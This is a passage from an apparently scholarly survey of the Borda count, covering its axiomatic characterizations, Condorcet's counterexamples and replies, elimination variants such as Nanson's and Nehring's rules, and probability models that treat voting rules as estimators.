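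A stricter test does single out the Borda count. Kelly and Qi (2018), in *Balancedness of Social Choice Correspondences*, call a rule *balanced* if the winners stay the same whenever one voter with x immediately above y and another with y immediately above x both switch the two items. The two switches may happen at different positions on the ballots. Kelly and Qi prove that the Borda count is the only balanced scoring rule for a fixed number of voters. For example, a rule that gives 10, 6, 4 and 0 points is not balanced. Under it, the ballots A≻B≻C≻D and C≻B≻A≻D elect A and C with 14 points each, but if both voters switch A and B, the winners are B and C. With the Borda points 3, 2, 1 and 0, A, B and C tie at 4 points before and after the switch.

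Unlike Young's theorem, this one uses no axiom that compares electorates of different sizes, but it assumes a scoring rule from the start. Without that assumption, balancedness is much less selective, because any rule that depends only on margins satisfies it, including Copeland's, which counts each item's head-to-head victories.

Two other properties distinguish the Borda count. Merlin reports that Smith, and later Fishburn and Gehrlein, proved that it is the only scoring rule that never elects an item that loses every head-to-head contest. Farkas and Nitzan found in 1979 that its winners are the items closest to unanimity, meaning they need the fewest swaps of neighbouring items to reach the top of every ballot. In the five-voter profile, B needs 3 swaps, A needs 4 and C needs 8.

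### From winners to whole rankings

Young's theorem concerns only the winners. Nitzan and Rubinstein (1981), in *A further characterization of Borda ranking method*, prove a version for the full ranking. They apply neutrality, consistency and cancellation to society's ranking of each pair, and replace faithfulness with *monotonicity*. Monotonicity requires that if society ranks x at least as high as y, and one voter then raises x above some third item, x must finish strictly above y.

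They also allow a voter's pairwise preferences to form a cycle. Each voter is then like one round of a tournament in which every player meets every other player once, and an item's Borda score is its number of wins in that round. The wider range of ballots simplifies the proof. Only margins matter, so wins can be moved from one voter to another as long as the vote in each contest stays the same. If x has at least as many total wins as y, the wins can be rearranged so that x has at least as many as y on every ballot. Neutrality and monotonicity then imply that x ranks at least as high as y on each ballot, and consistency extends this result to all the ballots together.

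Nitzan and Rubinstein show that each axiom is needed. Without neutrality, for example, the other axioms would allow a rule that multiplies each item's centred score by a different constant. Without consistency, they would allow a rule that ranks items by the number of majorities they win and uses the Borda count to break ties.

### Maskin's theorem

The most recent major theorem starts from a different place, Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of around 1950. Arrow considered rules that turn voters' rankings into a ranking for society. He proved that with three or more items no such rule can meet four conditions:

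- it works for every profile (*unrestricted domain*);
- it puts x above y if every voter does (the *Pareto principle*);
- no single voter always decides the result (*nondictatorship*);
- its order of x and y depends only on how each voter orders x and y (*independence of irrelevant alternatives*).

The Borda count fails Arrow's independence condition. *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin, 2024) gives an example in which 45 per cent of voters rank A≻C≻B and 55 per cent rank B≻A≻C. The β values are 1.45 for A and 1.1 for B. If the first group moves C to the bottom, β for B rises to 1.55 and B overtakes A, although no voter has changed their ranking of A relative to B.

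Maskin thinks Arrow's condition is too strong. Its main appeal is that it prevents spoilers, such as Rubio in a simplified version of the 2016 Republican primary. Forty per cent of voters rank Trump≻Kasich≻Rubio, 35 per cent rank Kasich≻Trump≻Rubio and 25 per cent rank Rubio≻Kasich≻Trump. Trump wins under plurality, though 60 per cent prefer Kasich to Trump. If the last group moved Rubio from the top to the bottom, Kasich would win. Rubio is never between the other two on the ballots that change. In the Borda example, however, C starts out between A and B, and Maskin argues that its position may indicate how strongly those voters prefer A to B. A later section discusses this claim.

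*Modified independence* therefore lets society's order of x and y depend only on which of them is higher on each ballot and how many items lie between them. In the notation used here, that order can depend only on the differences r_ix − r_iy. The condition still rules out plurality and runoff voting.

Maskin adds three conditions that Kenneth May used in 1952 to single out majority rule for two items: anonymity, neutrality and *positive responsiveness*. Positive responsiveness means that if x rises relative to y on some ballots, x can't fall relative to y in the result, and a tie between them breaks in x's favour. The last two conditions are continuity and *ranking consistency*. If separate groups arrive at the same complete ranking without ties, ranking consistency requires only that the top item stays on top when the groups merge. Maskin calls Young's consistency "very strong" but finds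 that nearly every rule in the literature, including instant-runoff voting and Kemeny's rule, meets this weaker version.

With an unrestricted domain, these conditions leave only the Borda count. The Pareto principle and nondictatorship follow from the others.

A special case shows where the equal steps come from. Suppose voters submit only A≻B≻C, B≻C≻A and C≻A≻B. If each ballot has a third of the voters, A and B must tie. If A finished above B, renaming A to B, B to C and C to A would give the same ballots in the same proportions, so B would also have to finish above C, and C above A, which is impossible in a ranking. The same argument rules out B finishing above A.

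A is one place above B on both A≻B≻C and C≻A≻B. By modified independence, voters can switch between those two ballots without affecting the order of A and B. So A and B tie whenever exactly a third of voters submit B≻C≻A. By positive responsiveness, A is ahead if fewer than a third do, and B is ahead if more do.

This is the result the Borda count gives. At the tie, two thirds of the voters place A one step above B and one third place B two steps above A, so one voter's two-place lead for B offsets two voters' one-place leads for A. This rate of exchange between voters is not part of any axiom, and Maskin describes it as an "emergent property" of imposing the axioms together.

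The five-voter profile contains only ballots of this kind. Two of the five voters, more than a third, submit B≻C≻A, so B must finish above A. Anyone who thinks A should win there as the Condorcet winner has to reject some part of this argument, which uses neither ranking consistency nor continuity.

The general proof for three items groups voters by whether they rank A two places above B, one place above, one below or two below. If these groups' shares of the voters are b₂, b₁, b₋₁ and b₋₂, the Borda count ties A and B when 2b₂ + b₁ = b₋₁ + 2b₋₂. Every profile that meets this equation is a blend of four simple profiles in which symmetry and modified independence force a tie. Ranking consistency doesn't apply to ties, so Maskin changes each simple profile slightly so that they all give the same strict ranking, merges the changed profiles, and lets the changes shrink to zero. By continuity,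 the blend must also give a tie.

Each condition is necessary, because dropping it lets in at least one other rule.

| Condition dropped | A rule that meets the others |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | Majority rule |
| Modified independence | Runoff voting |
| Anonymity | Borda count with some voters weighted more heavily |
| Neutrality | Borda count with a bonus for one item |
| Positive responsiveness | Everything always ties |
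| Ranking consistency | A rule for three items devised by Gabriel Gendler |
| Continuity | Borda count with a different result at certain tied profiles |

The theorem assumes a continuum of voters, so any share of voters is possible and exact ties occur. Maskin leaves open how far the theorem holds for a finite number of voters. It is also unsettled whether a version about winners alone holds as generally.

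### Rejecting consistency

Supporters of Condorcet's principle have the clearest reason to reject Young's consistency, since no rule can satisfy both. In the eleven-voter example, the six additional voters produce a three-way tie, but four of them prefer B to A. A Condorcet supporter would say that this preference should count when the six join the other five. Saari answers that the six ballots cancel out, because each item appears equally often in each place, and the same voters also prefer A to C and C to B by 4 to 2. Young's consistency can't settle this disagreement, because accepting it already means accepting that a cycle carries no weight.

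Three years after his Borda theorem, Young, working with Levenglick, avoided the conflict by applying consistency to complete rankings instead of winners. If two committees agree on a consensus ranking, they must keep it when they merge. The axiom does not apply if they agree only on the top item. Only Kemeny's rule satisfies this version of consistency together with neutrality and a Condorcet condition for rankings. Kemeny's rule gives A≻B≻C for the five voters and a tie among the three submitted rankings for the other six. The two groups have no consensus ranking in common, so B's victory in the merged group does not violate the axiom.

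Goto and Nakada keep the Borda scores but apply them in rounds. A *recursive Borda rule* removes low-scoring items, recalculates the scores of the rest from the same ballots, and repeats. Baldwin's rule removes the lowest item each time, and Nanson's removes everything at or below the average. With the five voters, both rules remove C and then elect A by 3 votes to 2. When the six cyclic voters join, both still remove C, but B then wins by 6 votes to 5. The six don't change the Borda order of the three items, but they do change the order of A and B once C is removed. Goto and Nakada prove that, for this reason, no recursive Borda rule satisfies full consistency.

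They replace it with consistency about which items to remove in the current round, and add the condition that the rule must then treat the remaining items as a new election. They also weaken faithfulness, so that a lone voter's favourite only has to survive the first round. With neutrality and cancellation, these axioms leave only a class of recursive Borda rules that always elect the Condorcet winner. Borda scores do not appear in the axioms but are derived in the proof. More generally, a recursive Borda rule always elects the Condorcet winner exactly when it never removes an item with an above-average score. Any such item could be the Condorcet winner in another profile with the same scores, so a rule that removed it could eliminate the Condorcet winner.

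A defender of the ordinary Borda count can now reply that Maskin's theorem doesn't need Young's consistency, but the dispute then moves to modified independence, which is also a substantial assumption. Under it, a rule can use only differences in Borda scores, which excludes any rule that treats first place as special. With 4, 1 and 0 points for the three places, A leads B by 3 points on A≻B≻C but by only 1 on C≻A≻B, while modified independence requires the two ballots to count the same between A and B. Maskin excludes such rules because they allow spoilers. Anyone who thinks that voters care most about their first choice may not find that reason sufficient.

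### Rejecting cancellation

Cancellation conflicts with the idea that an item should win if more than half of the voters put it first. Merlin cites a 1992 theorem by Dominique Lepelley, which shows that plurality voting is the only rule that meets this condition together with anonymity, neutrality, consistency and continuity. Anyone who objects on these grounds to A's defeat in the five-voter profile, but wants to keep consistency, must give up cancellation.

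People who care about compromise also object to cancellation. When two equal camps rank A≻B≻C≻D and D≻C≻B≻A, cancellation requires a four-way tie, though B and C might seem safer choices because nobody ranks them last. The *antiplurality* rule, which elects the item with the fewest last places, would choose B and C, while plurality would choose A and D. Cancellation treats the two pairs alike because every head-to-head contest is tied.

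Defenders of cancellation can point out that every scoring rule that violates it sometimes elects an item that would lose one-on-one to each of the others, by the theorem of Smith and of Fishburn and Gehrlein. Borda's own example against plurality showed plurality doing this. Someone willing to give up scoring rules can reject cancellation more easily, but many majority-based alternatives satisfy it too.

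### What the axioms establish about the scale

Chebotarev and Shamis sort the results in their survey by whether they determine winners, an order or scores. Young's theorem determines the winners, while Nitzan and Rubinstein's theorem and Maskin's determine the order. None of the three supports reading the gaps between β values as amounts of anything. If we replaced every β with its cube, the winners and the order would stay the same and all three theorems would still hold, but the gaps would change. A theorem that determines the scores needs a numerical assumption, such as the exact recovery of margins in Barzilai and Golany's theorem, mentioned earlier.

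The midpoint of the Borda scale, (m − 1)/2, does have an axiomatic meaning. In *An axiomatic characterization of the Borda mean rule*, Brandl and Peters (2018) show that only one rule for dividing items into approved and disapproved satisfies neutrality, faithfulness, consistency and a condition on items that tie with all the others. That rule approves items with above-average Borda scores and disapproves those with below-average scores. The midpoint is therefore a natural place to divide the list, whatever the distances on either side mean.

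Axioms can also single out one version of the score when the original definition is ambiguous. Suzuki, Moretti and Ruellé (2026), in *Consistency, unanimity, and the Borda rule in social ranking*, rank individuals by the results of the teams they belong to. Teams can tie and a person can belong to several, so "the number of items below" can mean more than one thing. Suzuki and colleagues compare four definitions using an example of three researchers, including Alice and Bob, who publish alone or together in journals of different standing. Two definitions put Bob ahead of Alice, one puts Alice ahead, and one ties them. All four agree about any two people who belong to the same number of teams, provided that no teams tie. Only one stays consistent when two rankings with the same number of levels merge level by level. It gives a team one point for each level below it, however many teams that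 level contains, and adds up each person's points. They prove that it is the only rule that satisfies this consistency condition, closeness to unanimity, neutrality, a continuity condition, and the requirement that an extra team on the lowest level makes no difference.

The axioms in these theorems include no assumptions about how voters' rankings arise, so the theorems don't assume that voters share a latent order and can't show that they do.

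## Constructed elections that count against the Borda count, and the replies

Critics of the Borda count usually argue by constructing a profile in which the item with the highest β looks like the wrong winner. Defenders reply that this item is the right winner, or that the fault is smaller than it appears.

### Condorcet's 81 voters

Condorcet published the most famous example in 1785, referring to Borda only as "a celebrated Geometer". In Barnett's translation, he grants that the points method is simple and could avoid many of the faults of plurality voting, but says it is "not strictly protected" from them. His example has 81 voters and three candidates. The last three columns of the table divide the voters into groups that Saari uses in the reply discussed below.

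| Ranking | Voters | First cycle | Second cycle | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A≻B≻C | 30 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| A≻C≻B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B≻A≻C | 29 | 0 | 1 | 28 |
| B≻C≻A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| C≻A≻B | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| C≻B≻A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 81 | 30 | 3 | 48 |

A beats B by 41 votes to 40 and C by 60 to 21, so A is the Condorcet winner. B beats C by 69 to 12. Adding up each candidate's votes in these contests gives Borda totals of 101 for A, 109 for B and 33 for C, so B wins the Borda count.

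Changing the points would not make A win, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* explains. A has 31 first places, 39 second places and 11 last places, while B has 39, 31 and 11. If a first place is worth s₁ points and a second place s₂, B leads A by 8(s₁ − s₂), so B wins under every scoring rule that gives more points to a first place than to a second. In 1974, Peter Fishburn generalized the example by showing that for any number of items m ≥ 3, there is a profile in which every scoring rule puts at least m − 2 items above the Condorcet winner.

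Condorcet blamed the comparisons with C, which he thought irrelevant to the contest between A and B. A beats B by one vote, but B gets nine more votes against C than A does, and the Borda count adds up each candidate's votes from both of their contests.

### Does the cycle cancel?

Saari accepts the arithmetic but thinks B deserves to win. In line with his decomposition, he treats the 33 voters in the two cycles as a tie and sets them aside. The 48 who remain all put C last, and they prefer B to A by 28 to 20. A's majority over B depends on the first cycle, which contributes 20 votes for A and 10 for B. (Zwicker (1991), in *The voters' paradox, spin, and the Borda count*, separates out the cyclic part of the margins with a method that electrical engineers use for currents in a circuit.)

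A rule that always elects the Condorcet winner picks B from those 48 voters but A from all 81. This is the conflict with consistency described earlier. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proved that, under any such rule, adding a balanced cycle of voters can change the winner.

Risse (2005), in *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet*, objects that removing a cycle is not neutral. Taking out the 30 voters removes 20 votes for A over B and only 10 for B over A. Removing a ballot together with its exact reverse takes one vote from each side of every contest, and both camps can accept that. To remove cycles as well, Saari has to assume that the vote is meant to find out how high each candidate stands on the ballots, which is already the purpose of the Borda count. Someone who wants the ranking with the most support in the head-to-head votes, which is Kemeny's ranking, has no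 reason to agree.

Saari also argues that majority voting ignores the fact that voters are rational. Suppose three people vote on each pair separately, and A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 2 to 1. Five combinations of individual preferences could produce these results. In four of them, at least one voter has cyclic preferences, and only the fifth, the balanced cycle, consists entirely of rankings. Saari concludes that majority voting treats a balanced cycle of rational voters as if irrational people had voted. Risse replies that the dispute is about voters who submit rankings, which already rules out irrational voters.

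A further reply is that β also depends only on the margins, so the Borda count does not distinguish the five combinations either. Its advantage would have to be that it gives a tie and a tie is the right result for the sensible voters. But whether a cycle amounts to a tie was the original question. Saari's decomposition explains exactly why B wins, and it will satisfy anyone who already judges candidates by their places on the ballots, but it gives a supporter of Condorcet no independent reason to switch to the Borda count.

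### A majority favourite can lose

In Condorcet's example, no candidate has a majority of first places, and B has the most. Barnett notes that the Borda count can also defeat a candidate whom more than half of the voters rank first, although Condorcet gave no example of this. This happens in the five-voter profile, with three voters for A≻B≻C and two for B≻C≻A.

By Borda's own bound, first places alone guarantee that an item wins only if it has more than (m − 1)/m of them, where m is the number of items. The problem therefore grows with m. With ten items, suppose 89 of 100 voters rank A first and B second, while the other 11 rank B first and A last. A gets 801 points, and B wins with 811.

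A defender can say that B is first or second on every ballot, while 11 people rank A last of the ten items. If those 11 would find A intolerable, B may well be the better choice, but ranking A last doesn't show that they would. The other 89 people each give A a one-point advantage over B. The 11 each give B a nine-point advantage over A only because they rank the eight other items between the two.

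### How far a Condorcet winner can fall

Even when the Borda count fails to elect the Condorcet winner, it never ranks that item last. As shown earlier, a Condorcet winner's β is always above the midpoint, which is also the average for all the items, so some other item must be below the average. Similarly, an item that loses every contest has a β below the average, so it never wins. The mathematician Edward Nanson gave the general proof in *Cases of More than Three Candidates* (1882).

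The Condorcet winner can still finish second from last. Take 200 voters:

| Ranking | Voters |
|---|---|
| A≻B≻C≻D | 51 |
| A≻C≻B≻D | 51 |
| B≻C≻D≻A | 49 |
| C≻B≻D≻A | 49 |

A beats every rival by 102 to 98 and has a majority of first places. The Borda totals are 398 each for B and C, 306 for A, and 98 for D, so A comes third, just above the average of 300.

Diss and Tlidi (2016), in *Another perspective on Borda's paradox*, trace the result about last place to Daunou in 1803. Other scoring rules lack even this protection. As mentioned earlier, Fishburn and Gehrlein proved in *Borda's rule, positional voting, and Condorcet's simple majority principle* (1976) that, with enough voters, any of these rules can elect an item that loses all its contests.

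For three candidates, the reversal part of Saari's decomposition explains why every scoring rule except the Borda count can put a candidate first who loses both head-to-head contests. Adding pairs of ballots with opposite rankings leaves the vote difference in every contest unchanged, but under these other rules, adding enough of the right pairs will put the losing candidate first.

### Nanson's repair

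Nanson based the elimination method described earlier on the fact that a Condorcet winner's total is always above average. Each round removes every candidate whose total is no higher than the average. With Condorcet's 81 voters, the average is 81, so the method eliminates C, who has 33, and A then beats B by 41 to 40. With the 200 voters above, it eliminates D first. The new totals are 204 for A and 198 each for B and C. The average is 200, so B and C are eliminated and A wins.

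*Cases of More than Three Candidates* also covers elections without a Condorcet winner. Suppose each of l candidates beats each of the m − l others. The contests within the group of l give its members nl(l − 1)/2 votes, and each of the l(m − l) contests with outsiders gives them more than n/2. The average total within the group is therefore above n(m − 1)/2, the average for all the candidates. At least one member survives every round, so the winner comes from the group. The ordinary Borda count does not guarantee this. In the five-voter profile, A alone forms such a group, but B wins.

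Nanson expected each round to remove about half the candidates, so eight candidates would need about three rounds. He admitted that counting would be tedious with a large electorate. The University of Melbourne used his method until 1983.

The repair gives up several properties of the Borda count. Goto and Nakada showed in their work on recursive rules that it loses Young's consistency. It also loses the guarantee that moving a candidate up on a ballot can't hurt that candidate. Here is an example with eleven voters.

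| Ranking | Voters |
|---|---|
| A≻B≻C≻D | 4 |
| B≻A≻C≻D | 1 |
| D≻B≻C≻A | 3 |
| C≻D≻A≻B | 3 |

A, B and C start with 17 points each and D with 15, so D goes out. On the recount A and B have 12 and C has 9, so C goes out, and A beats B by 7 to 4. If the one voter who ranks B≻A≻C≻D moves A to the top, the first totals become 18 for A, 16 for B, 17 for C and 15 for D. B falls below the average of 16.5 and goes out with D. C then beats A by 6 to 5, so A loses the election because it gained support. Under the ordinary Borda count, the same change turns a three-way tie into an outright win for A.

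Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that, with four or more candidates, every rule that always elects the Condorcet winner can give some voters a better result if they stay at home. This applies to Nanson's method and to Duncan Black's simpler repair, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. The Borda count avoids the problem because every ballot adds more points to the candidates it ranks higher. Nanson's method also produces no single scale, since the scores change from round to round.

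### Adding items to the menu

Nanson's rounds can change the result because the order of β depends on which items voters rank. In the five-voter profile, A beats B by 3 to 2 if C is absent, but B leads by a point if C is included.

Adding more items increases B's lead. If k items replace C, and all five voters rank them directly below B, then A gets k + 1 points from each of three voters and none from the other two, a total of 3k + 3. B gets k points from each of the three and k + 1 from each of the two, a total of 5k + 2. B leads by 2k − 1 points. With no extra items A is one point ahead, and with ten B is 19 points ahead, even though every voter still ranks A and B in the same order and prefers B to all the extra items.

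Nehring (2018) shows in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice* that this device can overturn any majority short of unanimity. If 99 per cent of voters prefer A to B, 99 extra items are enough.

The philosopher Michael Dummett defended the Borda count against this kind of objection in a passage that Risse quotes. He saw the count as a rough measure of how strongly a voter prefers one option to another, based on the number of options the voter places between them. Adding options makes the measure less crude, so it can change the result. Anyone who calls that a fatal defect is assuming that majority preferences ought to decide. Maskin's weakened independence condition also allows the change, since the extra items lie between B and A on two of the ballots.

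Dummett's defence is much better for some menus than for others. Nehring imagines that A and B (lettered as in the five-voter profile) are projects and that each extra item is B with a few pennies thrown away. The voters' rankings of these items are predictable, so they add no information about A and B. Nehring accepts that if the extra items are unrelated to B and we know them only by their labels, B's better results against them may be some evidence in its favour. A longer list improves the measurement only if its items are reasonably spread out, and the Borda count includes no test of whether they are.

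### Clones and dominated items

The extra items are *clones* of B, because every voter ranks them together with B, with no other item in between. B also *dominates* them, because every voter prefers B to each of them. In the original five-voter profile, C is already a clone of B and dominated by it.

Clones that B does not dominate can have the opposite effect. Suppose six voters prefer A to B and four prefer B to A, so A leads by two points. Now add a clone of B, and let half of the voters on each side rank it above B and half below. A gets 12 points, while B and its clone get 9 each, so A's lead over B grows to three because A gets credit for beating the same opponent twice. The Borda count gives extra weight to comparisons with any option that appears on the list in several versions. The same problem arises with near-duplicate answers in the training data of AI reward models.

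Nehring's remedy is to weight the comparisons unequally. Each item k gets a weight w_k, the weights add up to 1, and the score of item j is the sum of w_k × d_jk over all k. Equal weights give the Borda order. Dominated items should get no weight, and clones should share the weight that one of them would have alone.

Nehring proves that the Borda count is the only scoring rule that never elects y when x beats y and also does better than y against every other item. This is a good reason to keep the rest of the Borda formula. Plurality voting can fail badly in such cases. If everyone ranks x second and the other items share the first places equally, x gets no votes, even though it beats each of the other items when there are at least three of them.

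The *Pluri-Borda* rule sets each item's weight equal to its share of first places. An item's score then depends on the chance that a randomly chosen voter prefers it to the favourite of another randomly chosen voter. Nehring derives these weights from two conditions. First, dominated items must have zero weight, so in a unanimous group all the weight goes to the favourite. Second, when groups merge, the new weights must be the average of the groups' weights, in proportion to their sizes.

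In the five-voter profile, A has a weight of 0.6, B has 0.4 and C has none. A scores 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 and B scores 0.6 × (−0.2) = −0.12, so A wins no matter how many dominated candidates we add below B. In Condorcet's election, B still wins, by 0.091 to 0.071, because C has 11 first places and no candidate dominates it, so comparisons with C still count. The rule therefore prevents added dominated candidates from changing the result without accepting Condorcet's view that third candidates are irrelevant.

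The weaknesses of Nehring's rule all appear in one example, in which 51 voters rank A≻B≻C, 25 rank B≻C≻A and 24 rank C≻B≻A. B wins by 0.115 to 0.010, although a majority of voters rank A first. B and C are clones, but the rule is immune to clones only when they tie with one another, and if C withdrew, A would beat B by 51 to 49. If the 24 voters who put C first moved B to the top instead, B would dominate C, C would lose its weight, and A would win. B would thus lose by gaining support, as A did under Nanson's method.

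Nehring responds to this last problem by arguing that we expect extra support to help only if everything else stays the same, and here the weights also change. That explains the result, but it may not satisfy B's supporters. Nehring does not present the plurality weights as ideal.

### What one constructed election can prove

A single profile can refute a claim that a rule always behaves in a certain way. With three items, the vote totals are linear functions of the numbers of voters who hold each of the six possible rankings. *How many voters are needed for paradoxes?* therefore writes each paradox as a set of linear inequalities and looks for the smallest whole numbers of voters that satisfy them.

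Condorcet and Borda can conflict with as few as five voters. With three voters, a Condorcet winner has at least 4 points and no rival can have more than 4. With four voters, the winner's minimum is 6 and a rival's maximum is 5. With five, the minimum is 6 and the maximum is 7, so a rival can outscore the Condorcet winner. These are the totals of A and B in the five-voter profile.

Solving the inequalities shows that such an election is possible, but not how often one occurs, which depends on how people come to their rankings. The election in Condorcet's example is also very close. If a single voter who ranks A directly above B had switched them, B would have been the Condorcet winner as well as the Borda winner.

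Risse argues that before counting a strange result against a rule, critics must ask whether it also looks strange to someone who accepts the reasons for the rule and, if so, whether those reasons outweigh it. By that test, Condorcet's example with 81 voters should not trouble a supporter of the Borda count, who thinks that comparisons with C are relevant. The example with 99 slightly worse copies of B is more damaging, because the copies don't help even someone who wants to measure strength of preference. Dummett proposed remedies for this problem.

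Nitzan and Nitzan (2024), in *Balancing democracy*, try to measure how serious each conflict is. When the Borda count overrules a majority, they measure the harm as the majority's lead divided by the size of the majority. When majority rule overrules the Borda order, they measure it as the difference between the two Borda totals divided by the larger one. In the five-voter profile, the harm is 1/3 under the Borda count and 1/7 under majority rule, so the measure favours majority rule. In Condorcet's election, the harm is 1/41 (0.024) under the Borda count and 8/109 (0.073) under majority rule, so on this measure Condorcet's own example favours the Borda count.

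Nitzan and Nitzan find that majority rule has the lower expected cost over many simulated profiles. But their measure of majority rule's cost depends on where the Borda scale puts its zero, which is only a convention. If the three places are worth 1, 0 and −1 points instead of 2, 1 and 0, A and B have totals of 1 and 2 in the five-voter profile. The cost of majority rule then rises from 1/7 to 1/2, and the Borda count becomes the rule with the lower cost.

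## Probability models: finding a true order and matching the majority

To estimate how often the Borda count goes wrong, theorists need a model of how voters form their rankings. Some models assume a true order that every voter sees imperfectly, and theorists use them to test whether a rule recovers that order. If a model assumes no true order, they measure how often the Borda winner is also the Condorcet winner.

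### Condorcet's model of error

Condorcet assumed that the items have a true order and that a voter who compares two of them orders them correctly with probability p. This probability is above 1/2 and the same for every voter and pair, and the errors are independent. If a voter's comparisons form a cycle, the voter discards them all and starts again, so every ballot is a ranking. Statisticians now call this *Mallows' model*.

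The five voters, three with A≻B≻C and two with B≻C≻A, cast 15 pairwise votes in total. If the true order is A≻B≻C, then 11 of those votes are right and 4 are wrong, so the probability of the ballots is proportional to p¹¹(1 − p)⁴. Dividing by (1 − p)¹⁵ leaves r¹¹, where r = p/(1 − p) is the odds of a correct vote. The same calculation applies to the other five orders, and the restarts affect all six equally.

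| Supposed true order | Votes that agree with it | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| A≻B≻C | 11 | r¹¹ |
| B≻A≻C | 10 | r¹⁰ |
| B≻C≻A | 9 | r⁹ |
| A≻C≻B | 6 | r⁶ |
| C≻A≻B | 5 | r⁵ |
| C≻B≻A | 4 | r⁴ |

Since r is greater than 1, the most likely order is the one that agrees with the most votes, whatever the value of p. This is Kemeny's ranking, here A≻B≻C. Condorcet worked out only the cases of two and three candidates. In *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, Young (1988) showed that Condorcet's argument leads to Kemeny's ranking for any number of items, including when the majorities form a cycle.

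### The item most likely to be best

Someone who has to choose one item doesn't need the whole order. Suppose all six orders were equally likely before the vote. The chance that A is best is then proportional to r¹¹ + r⁶, the sum for the two orders with A on top. The sum is r¹⁰ + r⁹ for B and r⁵ + r⁴ for C. B is more likely than A to be best as long as r is below about 1.466, which means p is below about 0.594.

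If p is 0.55, for example, B has a 44 per cent chance of being best and A has a 40 per cent chance. A≻B≻C is still the most likely order, at 29 per cent, but the other order with A on top is unlikely, while both orders with B on top are fairly likely.

When p is close enough to 1/2, the Borda winner is always the item most likely to be best. If r = 1 + e, with e very small, then rᵏ is roughly 1 + ke, so an item's chance of being best depends on the sum of the exponents over all the orders that put it on top. This sum is 17 for A, 19 for B and 9 for C. Half the orders with A on top put B above C and half put C above B, so the votes between B and C add the same amount to A's sum whichever way they went. The same is true for the other items, so only an item's own head-to-head votes make a difference, and they add up to its Borda total. With five voters and three items, the sum is twice the Borda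 total plus 5.

When p is close to 1, the term with the largest exponent outweighs all the others, and the item at the top of Kemeny's ranking is the most likely to be best.

Elkind and Shah, in *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational*, think Young's own argument for the Borda result was flawed. Young argued from an example and seems to have calculated as if voters could submit cycles. Procaccia and colleagues later proved the result for rankings. With three items the mistake makes no difference, because fixing the best item leaves only one pair, which can't form a cycle. Elkind and Shah also show that the Borda result still holds even if the true comparisons can contain cycles, with "best" meaning better than every other item.

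How close p must be to 1/2 depends on the number of voters. Replacing the five-voter profile with ten copies of it multiplies every exponent by ten and lowers the threshold for p from 0.594 to 0.510. With a hundred copies, or 500 voters, the threshold is 0.501. So Young's result supports the Borda count when a few voters do little better than guessing, but hardly at all in a large electorate.

Even with five voters the case for B is doubtful. If the true order is A≻B≻C, the five ballots are most probable when p is about 0.70, and at that value A has a 62 per cent chance of being best and B 37 per cent. Five ballots are too few to estimate p confidently, but anyone who prefers B on Young's grounds needs a reason beyond these ballots to think the voters were close to guessing.

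### Noise models that make the Borda count the best estimate

The Borda count does better if voters make errors of a different kind. Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, look for a pattern of errors that would justify a given rule. The Borda count is justified if a ballot's probability is proportional to 2 raised to the score it gives the item that is truly best. With three items, a voter is then twice as likely to put the best item first as second, and twice as likely to put it second as last. Multiplying these probabilities over independent voters gives a likelihood proportional to 2 raised to the item's total score, so the item with the highest total is the most likely to be best. For the five voters, the relative likelihoods are 2⁶ = 64 for A, 2⁷ = 128 for B and 2² = 4 for C.

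Young had proposed a mechanism that produces such ballots in 1986, which Pivato (2011), in *Voting rules as statistical estimators*, describes. Each voter compares the best item correctly with each of the others with probability p, but tosses a coin for every pair that doesn't include the best item. B is then r times as likely as A to be best, however accurate the voters are. (Young also speculated, according to Pivato, that Condorcet knew or suspected that the Borda count had a justification of this kind and ignored it to snub his rival.)

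The mechanism is hard to believe, because a voter who can tell the best item from the second best should have some idea how the second best compares with the worst. Having a noise model also does little to distinguish Borda from other scoring rules, since Conitzer and Sandholm's proof works for all of them, with each rule's points in place of Borda's. Plurality voting, for instance, suits voters who are more likely than chance to put the best item first but otherwise place it at random.

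Some rules have no such model because they are inconsistent. If voters are independent and equally prone to error, an item that is the most likely to be best given each of two groups' ballots must also be the most likely given both, because the likelihoods multiply. Rules that always elect the Condorcet winner can violate this requirement, so they fail as estimates of the best item, although Kemeny's rule succeeds as an estimate of the whole order. Pivato proves that, apart from a symmetry condition, the rules with such a model are exactly those that add up points from each ballot for each possible outcome. Kemeny's rule qualifies because a ballot can give points to a whole order.

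*Borda and the Maximum Likelihood Approach to Vote Aggregation* (Truchon, 2006) gives a more believable model that supports the full Borda order as well as the winner. In Condorcet's model, voters are as likely to confuse the best item with the worst as with the second best, but in Truchon's, they find items easier to tell apart the further apart they are in the true order. The odds that a voter orders two items correctly are r for neighbours and rᵏ for items k places apart. If voters order neighbours correctly 60 per cent of the time, they order items two places apart correctly 69 per cent of the time, and the top and bottom of a list of ten 97 per cent of the time.

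Each vote now counts in proportion to the distance between the two items in the proposed order. For the five voters, A≻B≻C has an exponent of 3 + 5 + 2 × 3 = 14, because the votes for A over C count double. B≻A≻C has an exponent of 2 + 3 + 2 × 5 = 15, so it is more likely for every r above 1. Truchon proves the general result by swapping two neighbours in a proposed order. Each of the other items is then one place nearer to one neighbour and one place further from the other, and the exponent changes by exactly the difference between the two neighbours' Borda totals. An order can therefore be the most likely only if it follows β.

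The Bradley–Terry model gives each item a number and sets the logarithm of the odds that one item beats another equal to the difference between their numbers. Truchon's model is the special case in which the numbers are evenly spaced, which turns Borda's equal steps into an assumption about voters' errors. Voters plausibly make fewer mistakes about items that are far apart, but there is no general reason for the odds to grow by the same factor at every step.

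### How many votes it takes

A rule can be a good estimator without always returning the most likely order, provided it finds the true order from a reasonable number of votes. Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*, calculate how many ballots from Mallows' model various rules need to return the whole true order with probability at least 1 − ε. No rule needs fewer than Kemeny's. For m items and a given p, Kemeny's rule needs a number of ballots proportional to ln(m/ε), so doubling the number of items adds only a constant number.

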